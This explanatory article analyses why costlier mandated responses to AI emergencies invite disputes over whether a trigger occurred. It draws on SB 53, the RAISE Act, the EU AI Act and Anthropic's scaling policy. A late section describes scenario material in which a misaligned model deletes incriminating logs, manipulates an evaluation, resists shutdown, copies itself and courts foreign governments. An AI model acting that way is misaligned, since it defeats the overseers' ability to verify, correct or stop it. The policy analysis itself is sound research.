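# How the severity of a mandated response raises incentives to dispute an AI trigger

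## Triggers, certification and mandated responses for AI emergencies

Governments and AI companies have begun to write rules for emergencies that have not happened yet. Each rule specifies an event, such as the theft of a powerful model or a test result suggesting that a model could help someone build a weapon, and an action that must follow. The action may range from reporting to a state office to halting development of a company's main product. Critics of these rules have noticed that the more severe the action, the more reason the people who would bear it have to argue that the event did not occur. The strength of this effect depends on details that vary a good deal from rule to rule, above all who decides whether the event has occurred and what they would lose by deciding that it has.

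Suppose a company gives its new model a set of questions and planning tasks to test whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Under the company's published policy, if the model does well enough to give an amateur real help, the company must add safeguards before release. The test result is the *trigger*, an event or measurement that a rule names in advance as requiring a response. The added safeguards are the *mandated response*, and its *severity* is how much money, time and business the company loses by adding them. Between the trigger and the response, someone must officially find that the model has passed. That finding is the *certification*, and whoever makes it is the *certifier*, in this case the company itself. A *dispute* is any effort to prevent, delay or reverse the finding, including attacking the test, redefining a pass or simply declining to decide.

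The example resembles existing practice. The AI developer Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which dates from September 2023, ties safeguards to capability thresholds, meaning named levels of ability. In October 2024, Anthropic's plans for one set of these safeguards included vetting some users, filtering questions and answers in real time, monitoring completed exchanges more slowly and thoroughly, and patching newly found ways around the filters. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

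In AI policy, an *if-then commitment* is a promise that if a model can do X, its developer will do Y. People who disagree about whether X will ever happen can still agree on Y, and nobody has to carry out Y until there is evidence of X. This delay is also the weakness, because the whole burden of Y arrives at once when somebody certifies X.

### The rules in force and in prospect

Three laws require developers to report AI incidents: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) and the European Union's AI Act. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, describes one way to comply with the AI Act. The table lists the responses from lightest to heaviest, as of December 2026.

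| Mandated response | Rule | Deadline | Certifier | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report to the state | SB 53 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Developer | Law, in force |
| Report to the state | RAISE Act | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Developer | Law, in force from January 1, 2027 |
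| Report to the EU's AI Office | AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Developer | Law; the Code is voluntary |
| Added safeguards | Company policies such as the RSP | No calendar date | Developer | Mostly voluntary |
| Halt, restriction or recall | Code of Practice, Measure 4.2 | Before going further with the model | Developer | Voluntary |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | AI Act, Article 93 | None stated | European Commission | Law, at the Commission's discretion |
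| Shutdown | Various schemes | Varies | Varies | Proposals |

### Reports

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of "frontier" models, those that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, to report any "critical safety incident". The Act defines four kinds. The first is tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves) that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialized. The Act uses this term for the danger that a model contributes, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion of property damage. The model must contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The third is loss of control over a model that causes death or injury.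 The fourth, which does not require any harm to have occurred, is a model deceiving its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical problem with requiring harm. A developer may see that a thief has copied its weights but not what the thief then does with them. The paper quotes a slightly wider definition from the Act's whistleblower chapter, under which damage to property is enough for a theft to count. The narrower definition that governs reports requires death or bodily injury.

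California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so in practice the developer is the certifier. On the reporting form, the developer gives the reasons why the incident qualifies. The state's Office of Emergency Services reviews developers' reports and may review reports from the public, but the Act gives it no power to order a company to act on them. A large developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

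New York adopted the four-part definition and shortened the deadline to 72 hours. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* lists that limit among the most contentious points in the negotiations. The final law kept it but dropped third-party audits and reduced the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

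The starting point of New York's clock matters as much as its length. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, her memo, reprinted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), counted the 72 hours from when the developer itself determined that an incident had occurred. Under that wording, a developer could avoid missing the deadline by never making a determination. Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the clock also starts when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This lets the state argue afterwards that the developer should have known, which reduces the advantage of declining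 to decide.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". (Article 73 sets a separate duty for AI systems in uses that the Act classes as high-risk, and the European Commission's 2025 draft guidance on that article keeps the two apart.) The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets exact deadlines: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The Code lists the theft of model weights as an example of a cybersecurity breach,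 whether or not anyone dies. The deadline for reporting such a theft is shorter than for a death, presumably because a stolen model can go on doing damage.

### Safeguards, halts and shutdowns

When the required response is added safeguards, there is no calendar deadline. The safeguards are a condition of going further, and the company decides whether that condition applies. Anthropic still commits to a fixed minimum of protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds. There are few outside checks on its findings. Williams and Freund describe an annual third-party review, which covers procedure, and an independent review of the company's risk reports, which applies only under narrow conditions. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, authority to request external review of those reports. The company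 also controls the definitions. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying the change would help it track the threat better. That may well be so, but outsiders have little means of checking whether a revision corrects the threshold or merely suits the company.

Anthropic's policy also included a pledge to pause until February 2026, when the company dropped it but noted that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, particularly on pausing deployment.

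Measure 4.2 of the European Code is the most explicit current halting rule. Signatories "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If they have not, or can foresee that they soon will not, they must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add protections and assess it again. The trigger is a judgment rather than an event, and Measure 4.1 lets the signatory set the criteria for it, within limits. For the main risks, the company must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and allow a safety margin for errors in testing. It must also send a detailed justification to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft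 and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI as a signatory to the safety chapter alone. It does not list Meta.

California came closest to mandating shutdowns with SB 1047, which would have required developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an early draft of SB 53 included only a disclosure requirement on this point. The enacted text has no shutdown requirement. Schemes in which responses escalate in steps to a shutdown of computing power remain proposals.

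### How much the law compels

The binding laws, then, mainly compel developers to write things down and send them in. There are three qualifications.

Both state laws require a large developer to comply with the safety framework it has published or face the same fines as for a missed report. This gives the company's promises some legal force, but the company chooses what to promise. SB 53 prescribes no particular standards, according to a later analysis for the California State Assembly. Under SB 53, a developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic, as Williams and Freund note, has a separate compliance framework for its statutory duties, so a breach of the RSP does not necessarily break the law.

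In Europe, Article 55 obliges developers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks whether or not they have signed the Code. This could be expensive, but the duty is general and has no named trigger, and the Code is only one way to show compliance.

The closest thing to a binding halt is in the European Commission's *Article 93*, which lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate". The timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) had this power starting on August 2, 2026. The certifier is outside the company, but no event obliges the Commission to act, so Article 93 creates a power to respond rather than a mandated response. The Commission's AI Office may also first open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments. The Commission may then make those commitments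 binding and close the matter.

Reports cost companies little, and statutes define them and set deadlines of hours or days. Safeguards and halts can cost a great deal, but they mostly depend on a finding by the company that would pay for them, under definitions it can rewrite.

### Who has something at stake

Developers have the clearest interest in disputing a trigger, since they pay for the response and usually make the finding too. Their investors lose money when a launch is delayed. Rival firms may gain or lose from a finding. A halt at one company gives the others time to pull ahead, and Anthropic gave that danger as its main reason for rewriting its policy. But under the Code, a serious incident involving "a similar model" can oblige a company to revise its own risk assessment, so a finding at one developer may also create obligations for its competitors.

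Governments want both early warning and a thriving industry, and some use the technology themselves. The California and New York laws both leave risks from lawful federal activity out of their definitions of catastrophic risk. Safety advocates may favour a halt for other reasons and press for a finding on thin evidence, much as a developer may resist a finding despite strong evidence. The public suffers if a real emergency goes uncertified, and loses a useful service if somebody certifies a false one. It will see little of the argument, because both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and will publish anonymised annual summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028.

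### Event, definition and justification

People who argue over a trigger tend to conflate three questions: whether the event occurred, whether it meets the rule's definition, and whether the response is justified. Suppose a developer finds that its model has disabled part of the software that monitors it. Engineers can establish from the logs whether this happened. Whether it is a critical safety incident under SB 53 is a matter of interpretation. It depends on whether the model deceived anyone or just took a clumsy shortcut, whether the test was designed to elicit such behaviour, and whether the episode showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. Two honest engineers with the same logs could disagree on each point. Someone who agrees that the event occurred and meets the definition may still think that withdrawing the model would do more harm than good.

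Gomez and colleagues draw a related distinction between the available data, the definitions, and the logic of the trigger. They ran ten incidents through their own escalation framework and found that gaps in data or definitions carry through to later steps, because nobody can score a harm that the rule leaves undefined. This was a desk exercise by the framework's designers, so it is better evidence of where definitions fail than of how often companies exploit the gaps. In one of their examples, a breach affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. It would fall below both of California's numerical thresholds even if nobody disputed that it happened. They prefer the style of the EU's rules for financial firms, which leave less to dispute because they use several moderate, measurable thresholds, such as an outage of more than 24 hours.

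Rule-writers have also tried to separate certification from blame. A recital to the Code says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and New York's law still lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. Both provisions make it less risky to certify an incident.

A mandated response is meant to settle in advance whether the action is justified, so that the action follows once the certifier has made the finding. But that question is hard to set aside. A developer that thinks a halt would be foolish in the circumstances cannot object on that ground under the rule, but it can still dispute whether the event occurred or whether it meets the definition.

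## Why a costlier response gives more reason to dispute the trigger

How hard a developer presses such a dispute depends largely on what it would save by winning. Disputing is expensive. It takes lawyers, outside experts, rival tests and the time of senior staff, and it may sour relations with the regulator. In return the developer gets a lower chance of certification. If it looks only to its own accounts, it will dispute when

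(p − q) × S > D

Here p is the chance of certification if the developer does not dispute the trigger and q is the chance if it does, so disputing lowers the chance by p − q. S is the severity of the mandated response, measured as the cost to this developer alone, and D is the cost of disputing.

Suppose that a company expects the certifier to find against it with a probability of 0.9, and that spending $50 million on a dispute would reduce this to 0.6. If the response is a pause in development that would cost the company $10 billion, the dispute is worth 0.3 × $10 billion, or $3 billion, which is sixty times what it costs. If the response is a $20 million audit, the same dispute is worth only $6 million, so the company would do better not to dispute the finding. These figures are invented, as are those in the variations below.

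With these numbers, disputing the trigger becomes worthwhile when the response costs about $167 million. Disputing the audit would lose money even if success were certain, because cutting the chance of an audit from 0.9 to zero saves an expected $18 million. Disputing the pause would be worthwhile if spending $50 million lowered the chance of a pause by more than half a percentage point, so a severe response can justify paying for arguments that will probably fail.

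Companies choose how much to spend on a dispute, and litigation offers some evidence on how that choice varies with the stakes. *Litigation Costs in Civil Cases* (Lee and Willging, 2010) analysed a survey of attorneys in American federal civil cases that ended in the last quarter of 2008, using answers from 828 attorneys for plaintiffs and 715 for defendants. On both sides, a 1% rise in the money at stake went with a 0.25% rise in legal costs, after allowing for the case's length, complexity and many other factors. At that rate, a tenfold rise in the stakes goes with about 78% more spending. This suggests that the effort put into disputing a trigger rises with the severity of the response, but far less than proportionally. The analogy is loose, because the figures are the attorneys' own estimates and cover the whole cost of a lawsuit. Litigants can also settle by splitting the sum, whereas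 a trigger has either occurred or not.

### When a cheap finding leads to a costly one

If companies don't dispute responses that cost them little, rule-writers might start with an audit and keep the pause for later. A *graduated response* is a set of responses of rising severity, each with its own trigger. Together they form an *escalation ladder*, and each response with its trigger is a *rung*. Based on the arithmetic so far, companies should have little reason to dispute the trigger on the bottom rung.

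But a company can also consider the costlier rungs that may follow. The *link between rungs* is how much certifying one rung raises the chance that a costlier rung follows. Suppose that certifying the audit's trigger raises the chance of the $10 billion pause by 10 percentage points. The company then has $20 million at stake in the audit and another $1 billion (a tenth of $10 billion) in the possible pause. Disputing the audit is now worth 0.3 × $1.02 billion, or $306 million, about six times what the dispute costs.

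| What the company faces | Amount at stake | Value of the dispute | Worth $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit with no link to a pause | $20 million | $6 million | No |
| Audit that adds 10 points to the chance of a pause | $1.02 billion | $306 million | Yes |
| Pause | $10 billion | $3 billion | Yes |

The company will leave the audit alone only if 0.3 × ($20 million + link × $10 billion) is less than $50 million, which means the link must be below about 1.5 percentage points. If the top rung were a shutdown costing $100 billion, the limit would fall to about 0.15 points. A very severe top rung can make the first rung contentious even if hardly anyone expects the response to escalate that far.

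A finding on the first trigger can make the next one more likely in several ways. The auditors may find the evidence that the next trigger requires. A definition that the company accepts for the first trigger may bind it at the second, and once a finding is public, officials who take no further action may look negligent. The next response adds to the company's reason to dispute the first trigger only to the extent that the first finding makes that response more likely. A model that passes one capability threshold is often close to the next, but winning the first dispute would not change that.

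Rule-writers cannot aim to reduce the link to zero, because one purpose of an early audit is to uncover dangers that call for a stronger response. They can try to remove the parts of the link that don't depend on evidence, for instance by stating that a company that accepts an audit concedes nothing about the test for a pause. The part that comes from the auditors' findings will remain, and a company that suspects its model is dangerous has the most to fear from it.

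### How much proof an honest certifier should want

Severity also gives an impartial certifier a reason to hesitate. Suppose a response costs C in total across everyone affected, and averts a loss of L if the danger is real. Ordering the response costs C whether or not the danger is real, while holding back carries an expected loss of L times the probability of danger. The response is therefore worth ordering when that probability exceeds C divided by L. The more a response costs relative to the loss it would avert, the surer of the danger the certifier needs to be before ordering it.

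A pause that costs $10 billion and would avert a loss of $100 billion is worth ordering once the probability of danger passes 10%. If the pause cost $40 billion, the certifier should wait until that probability passes 40%. This higher threshold doesn't depend on anyone having a bad motive. A certifier would often be wrong to demand the same proof for a pause as for an audit.

*Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (Andreoni, 1991) showed that if courts convict only when guilt is beyond reasonable doubt, the probability of conviction falls as the penalty rises. Earlier models of law enforcement had treated the size of a fine and the probability of punishment as separate choices for the policy maker. Andreoni's result also comes from a model, but it can be checked against the record of English juries in capital cases between 1772 and 1871.

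The blog post *How to Be Reasonable* (2016) uses a different simple model and reaches the opposite conclusion, that jurors should require weaker evidence when the sentence is harsher. A 50-year sentence would then call for less proof than a year in jail. The model sets the standard of proof by balancing an average person's risk of being convicted against their risk of becoming a victim of crime. The post describes the model as too simple to give useful numerical cutoffs, but it shows that the tent example assumes L stays the same while C goes up. A harsher response may also prevent more harm. If a pause costs 500 times as much as an audit but averts a loss 1,000 times as large, it needs half as much proof. A harsher response should therefore raise an honest certifier's standard of proof only when the cost increases by a larger factor than the harm prevented.

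Making the response less harmful lowers the standard for triggering it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers emergencies in which governments might have to shut down networks or even power supplies to contain an AI system. He argues that decision-makers are more likely to authorise a necessary shutdown if they know the damage will be manageable, though he presents this as plausible and does not test it. He therefore recommends preparing food supplies, pharmaceutical supply chains and backup power in advance. His framework does not cover how to detect or verify the emergency, which is where disputes occur. Such preparation should make an honest certifier more willing to act, but it would do much less to placate a developer, which would lose revenue during a shutdown regardless of these preparations.

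### Honest doubt and interested denial

A careful certifier and a self-interested company may both say that the evidence is too thin, but they differ in whose costs and losses they count. A developer would pay much of the cost of a pause but suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe, since most of the victims would be other people. If it would bear the whole $10 billion cost of the pause and a fifth of the $100 billion loss, the pause is worthwhile for the company only if the probability of danger exceeds $10 billion divided by $20 billion, or 50%. The threshold is 10% when everyone's losses are counted. Between 10% and 50%, the company benefits from resisting at everyone else's expense. Below 10%, it is right to resist, whatever its motives.

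Arms control has the same difficulty. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, notes that Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, and East Asian states took little interest in restoring Iraq's. A distant violation did not threaten them much, so they had little reason to join in penalties. Roberts also remarks that other governments must find it more convenient to argue with the United States about evidence than to agree to punitive measures.

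But Roberts also gives those governments a respectable reason to argue. In the 1980s the Reagan administration alleged that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons, known as "Yellow Rain", in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to persuade many of its allies, who concluded that they could not trust American evidence. The Clinton administration later struggled to convince critics that a pharmaceutical plant it had bombed in Sudan was making weapons. An ally that had seen these episodes could want better proof next time and also welcome an excuse to avoid imposing sanctions. Roberts does not separate the two motives, and doing so would probably be difficult.

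People who doubt a problem may not be able to separate their doubt from their dislike of the proposed solution. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), Campbell and Kay ran four studies on whether people doubt a problem more when they dislike the solution. In the main manipulation, participants read about climate change paired with either government regulation or a free-market solution (Physics Today, *Journalists examine the solution aversion response to climate science*). Republicans were more willing to accept that humans cause climate change when they read about the market solution. The fourth study found a similar effect among people with liberal views on gun control who were considering evidence about crime. Campbell said that a solution can be more immediately threatening than the problem (Duke Today, *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently*, 2014).

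If this carries over to AI triggers, an executive who dreads a halt may look at a worrying test result and sincerely find it unconvincing. A severe response would then lead to disputes even if no one had calculated that disputing was in their interest. The studies support this only indirectly. Campbell and Kay varied whether the solution suited the participants' ideology, not how burdensome it was, and the participants had no business to lose.

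*AI 2027*, a forecast published as a story in April 2025, has a scene that mixes the two kinds of objection. Researchers at a fictional company, OpenBrain, suspect that their best model, Agent-4, is secretly working against them, and they ask a committee of executives and officials to stop using it. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. The first reply is about whether the trigger has occurred, and the second is about what stopping would sacrifice. The second can properly affect how much evidence the committee should require, but it has no bearing on whether Agent-4 is trustworthy. Because the two are easy to confuse in a meeting, the committee could settle the required probability before the test results come in, when nobody yet knows which side the figure will help.

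### Is the evidence simply unclear?

People may dispute AI triggers mainly because the triggers are hard to judge. *The Law of Stop* (2026) observes that almost every element of a mechanism for stopping agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) is contested. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a serious incident can be an infringement of obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights". *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) says that applying this definition would first require someone to list all the relevant obligations, decide what would infringe each one, and work out which signs of infringement would appear in a developer's data. Honest people would disagree about the results even if the only response were a short report.

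Lee and Willging's figures suggest that complexity and stakes each affect litigation costs separately. With the stakes held constant, each additional point of factual complexity on a seven-point scale went with about 11% higher costs for plaintiffs and 13% for defendants. For defendants, a tenfold increase in the stakes went with about the same rise in costs as nearly five additional points of complexity. By that measure, ambiguity is a serious alternative to severity as an explanation for higher costs.

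Ambiguity and severity also interact. Ambiguity largely determines p − q, the amount by which a dispute can lower the chance of certification. If the logs leave no doubt that a thief copied a model, even heavy spending will do little to change the finding. If the question is whether an episode showed a "materially increased" risk, spending may change the finding considerably, and severity then determines whether that change is worth the money. A fair test of the severity argument would compare cases in which the evidence is equally ambiguous but the responses differ in cost.

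Severity may also cause ambiguity, because a company that writes its own trigger has more reason to leave it vague when the response would be expensive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises the AI company Magic's safety policy for such vagueness. Magic promises to delay or pause development "in the worst case" until it has dealt with a dangerous capability, but it sets no explicit threshold for pausing and does not specify what would count as dealing with the danger. Readers cannot tell from the policy's text alone whether the vagueness is self-serving or reflects the science, which does not yet offer a good measure to use instead.

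### Would a severe response prevent the event?

Defenders of severe responses can reply that severity is meant to prevent the trigger from occurring at all. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, examined the idea that the risk of detection deters a potential violator only if the violator also fears that the consequences will outweigh the gains. If that is right, a mild penalty would invite violations, and a heavy one could leave fewer events to dispute.

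This is compatible with fiercer disputes over the events that still occur. In a 1961 article that Roberts quotes, Iklé himself warned that even near-certain detection does not deter a country that expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". In Andreoni's model, conviction becomes less likely as the penalty rises, so he concludes that imposing the maximum penalty for every offence may encourage crime. Suppose a government doubles the cost of a pause to a developer from $10 billion to $20 billion, and certifiers become so reluctant that the chance of certification falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The developer's expected cost drops from $6 billion to $4 billion, which weakens its incentive to be careful.

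Deterrence also works better for some triggers than others. A heavy penalty for losing a model to thieves gives a company a reason to improve its security. But the ability that sets off a capability threshold may be one the company is trying to build. A model that can plan experiments for a pharmaceutical firm may also be able to help with a weapon. The company can avoid the trigger by giving up the product, or it can test less so that it doesn't find out the model has crossed the threshold.

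Magic's policy has a sensible guard against testing less. If the company's models exceed certain scores on ordinary benchmarks before it has developed adequate tests for dangerous capabilities, it must halt development until the tests are ready. Putting off the tests therefore does not reduce the chance of a halt and may cause one.

### Who gains from a finding, and who can organise

Just as a company that would lose from certification has reason to dispute it, those that would gain have reason to argue for it. If a competitor would earn an extra $2 billion during the leading company's pause and could raise the chance of certification by 10 percentage points, it has reason to spend up to $200 million arguing that the danger is real. In *AI 2027*, companies that have fallen behind OpenBrain recognise that they can no longer compete and press for immediate regulations to slow it down.

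A more severe response therefore raises the stakes for both sides, and we cannot tell from severity alone whether the resulting errors will be missed emergencies or false alarms. In Lee and Willging's survey, spending rose with the stakes at the same rate for plaintiffs and defendants. As the Yellow Rain affair showed, exaggeration by one side also helps the other side later, because a certifier that has heard several false alarms has good reason to discount the next one.

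The direction of the errors will depend partly on whether the people who bear the cost can organise. A company that bears the full $10 billion cost of a pause can pay for a $50 million dispute and keep the whole benefit. If the same cost is spread across ten million customers at $1,000 each, the dispute is worth $300 to each of them, but each would prefer that somebody else paid for it. A response can therefore be very costly in total and still meet little organised resistance.

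The people whom certification would protect are scattered too, and probably more so, since a catastrophe could harm people who have never used the product. A pause at a leading AI developer would fall heavily on the company and its investors, who already employ lawyers and lobbyists, so the pressure should be mostly towards denial. Anthropic, which was committed from 2023 to February 2026 to pausing, has described such pressure first-hand. The pressure might differ in an industry with several strong competitors, each able to pay for a campaign against the leader.

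### How an AI system could exploit the split

The AI system itself might have the most to lose from a shutdown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a system *misaligned* if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society, and lists giving false information and resisting shutdown among the possible results. A misaligned system acting to avoid shutdown could help people who already had reasons to dispute the finding, by supplying them with better arguments and casting doubt on the evidence against the system. It would not need to convince people who had no stake in the question. In terms of the first inequality, disputing would take less effort and be more likely to succeed.

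AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives an example using the characters of *AI 2027*. After a leaked memo alleges that Agent-4 is misaligned, the American president orders Agent-4 and a competitor's model, Elara-3, to test each other. Agent-4, which has already removed incriminating entries from its own logs, draws attention to the most suspicious parts of Elara-3's record, and the human scientists find the results ambiguous. The official report adds that a misaligned model could probably resist retraining, so acting on this ambiguous evidence would mean shutting the model down and starting again with different methods.

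The White House does order a shutdown, because it judges Agent-4 "more likely than not to be misaligned". That is a demanding standard if the danger is losing human control. Under the C/L rule, a government should wait for a probability above one half only if the loss is less than twice the cost of the shutdown.

The dispute then moves abroad. A Chinese model allied with Agent-4 encourages Chinese experts to question the American tests. A story spreads that the United States shut Agent-4 down because it would not serve American ambitions, which fits what Chinese leaders already believe. Agent-4 releases copies of itself and appeals directly to the leaders of several dozen other countries. It can expect them to be more receptive because, in the scenario, the United States and China have other advanced models and so lose less by giving up Agent-4. Countries without an alternative would lose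 more, so they have more reason to believe that the finding was false.

Kokotajlo (2020) had earlier made a historical case for the same mechanism in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. By the final assault on the Aztec capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and at least 80,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. Kokotajlo suggests that people should imagine one group of humans with AI advisers defeating another group, with the advisers ending up in charge, rather than a war between humans and robots. He says he is no historian and the cases prove nothing about AI. He also helped with the later scenario, so the two works are better read as one line of argument than as independent support.

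*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading models have resisted shutdown in some experiments, but questions whether this supports predictions of catastrophe. It argues that most of the results for twelve of the models tested by Schlatter and colleagues could well count as evidence *against* widespread resistance. It does not find strong evidence that models resist when both the request to shut down and the reasons for it are clear, and it recommends work on making such requests clear. A government would find that advice hard to follow while its officials were still arguing over whether the trigger had occurred.

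## Anthropic's commitment to pause, 2023 to February 2026

From 2023 to 2026, under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic was in the same position as the developer in the worked examples. It certified its own models and bore the consequences. One set of safeguards in the policy proved manageable, but the company came to believe that it could meet the next set only by pausing, perhaps for years. Anthropic therefore faced both a light response and a heavy one, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, has described how each looked from inside the company.

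### How the policy worked

The first version took effect on September 19, 2023. It sorted models and their safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Models at the time were ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks chosen to reveal early signs of self-replication. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to make its weights hard for criminals and other non-state attackers to steal. It could release the model only after experts had tried to misuse it and failed.

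The commitment to pause followed from this ordering. Anthropic wrote that following the scheme "implies that we commit to pause" training, or delay release, whenever its models advanced faster than its safeguards. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints", and it promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. Anthropic (2023) was more cautious in the public announcement, where it called the commitments an early iteration and warned that "rapid iteration and course correction" would almost certainly be necessary.

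The policy also covered doubtful test results. Anthropic was to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in technique), using tests designed to give early warning. If a model passed such a test before the safeguards were ready, the company had to stop training and then work out whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write a new test and update the policy before resuming. Otherwise training would stay stopped until the company had defined the next level and put its security measures in place. This arrangement was sensible because the company could not train during the review and so gained nothing by prolonging it.

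In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the fixed tests. Its opening summary still called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but the company now had to argue, from whatever evidence it had, that each model was well below the capability thresholds. If it could not, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed it to "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold, so doubt counted as a trigger. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the finding and had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before releasing the model.

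By May 2025 the policy had four main thresholds. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI R&D for AI research and development.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Required safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | ASL-3 |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4, not yet defined |
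| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher | ASL-3 security and a written case that the company has dealt with the risks of misaligned goals |
| AI R&D-5 | Speed up AI progress so that about two years' worth takes one | At least ASL-4 security, to stop states from stealing the weights |

If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic could use quicker substitutes that gave the same assurance. If it could not, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, and it would not train any model as capable until its security was adequate. The company thought it would rarely have to go that far.

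The higher safeguards remained almost undefined, so nobody could say exactly what the next level would require. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article from May 2025, pointed out that it had reached ASL-3 without doing so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". Anthropic had already recorded the change in its March 2025 changelog, explaining that dangerous abilities do not naturally arrive in matching levels.

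### The escape clause

Anthropic's commitment included an exception from the start, and the exception later widened. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it could foresee loosening its restrictions in "a situation of extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI would help in the defence. It would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case public as far as possible. In a footnote to the same version, Anthropic ruled out using competitors' conduct as an excuse, writing that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

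The second version came close to accepting that excuse. Anthropic might now lower its own requirements if another leading developer had passed a capability threshold, or would soon pass one, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that in that case "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it lowered its requirements, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own systems, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

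Williams and Freund observe that the clause made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle. They also see a perverse incentive, since a developer that wanted to use the clause would have reason to argue that its own model added little to the danger, even if it added a great deal. Besides denying that its model had crossed the threshold, the company could also admit that it had and understate the difference the model made. Outsiders would find this second claim harder to check, because it depends on what competitors' unreleased models can do and how well those competitors guard them.

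Anthropic rewrote the policy before it had to invoke the clause. Karnofsky had considered waiting until then, but feared that other developers would learn they could scrap such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient, and that nobody would be alarmed.

### Safeguards that Anthropic could afford

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. It had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but had warned that a successor might. With Opus 4 it could no longer rule out the risks those safeguards are meant to address.

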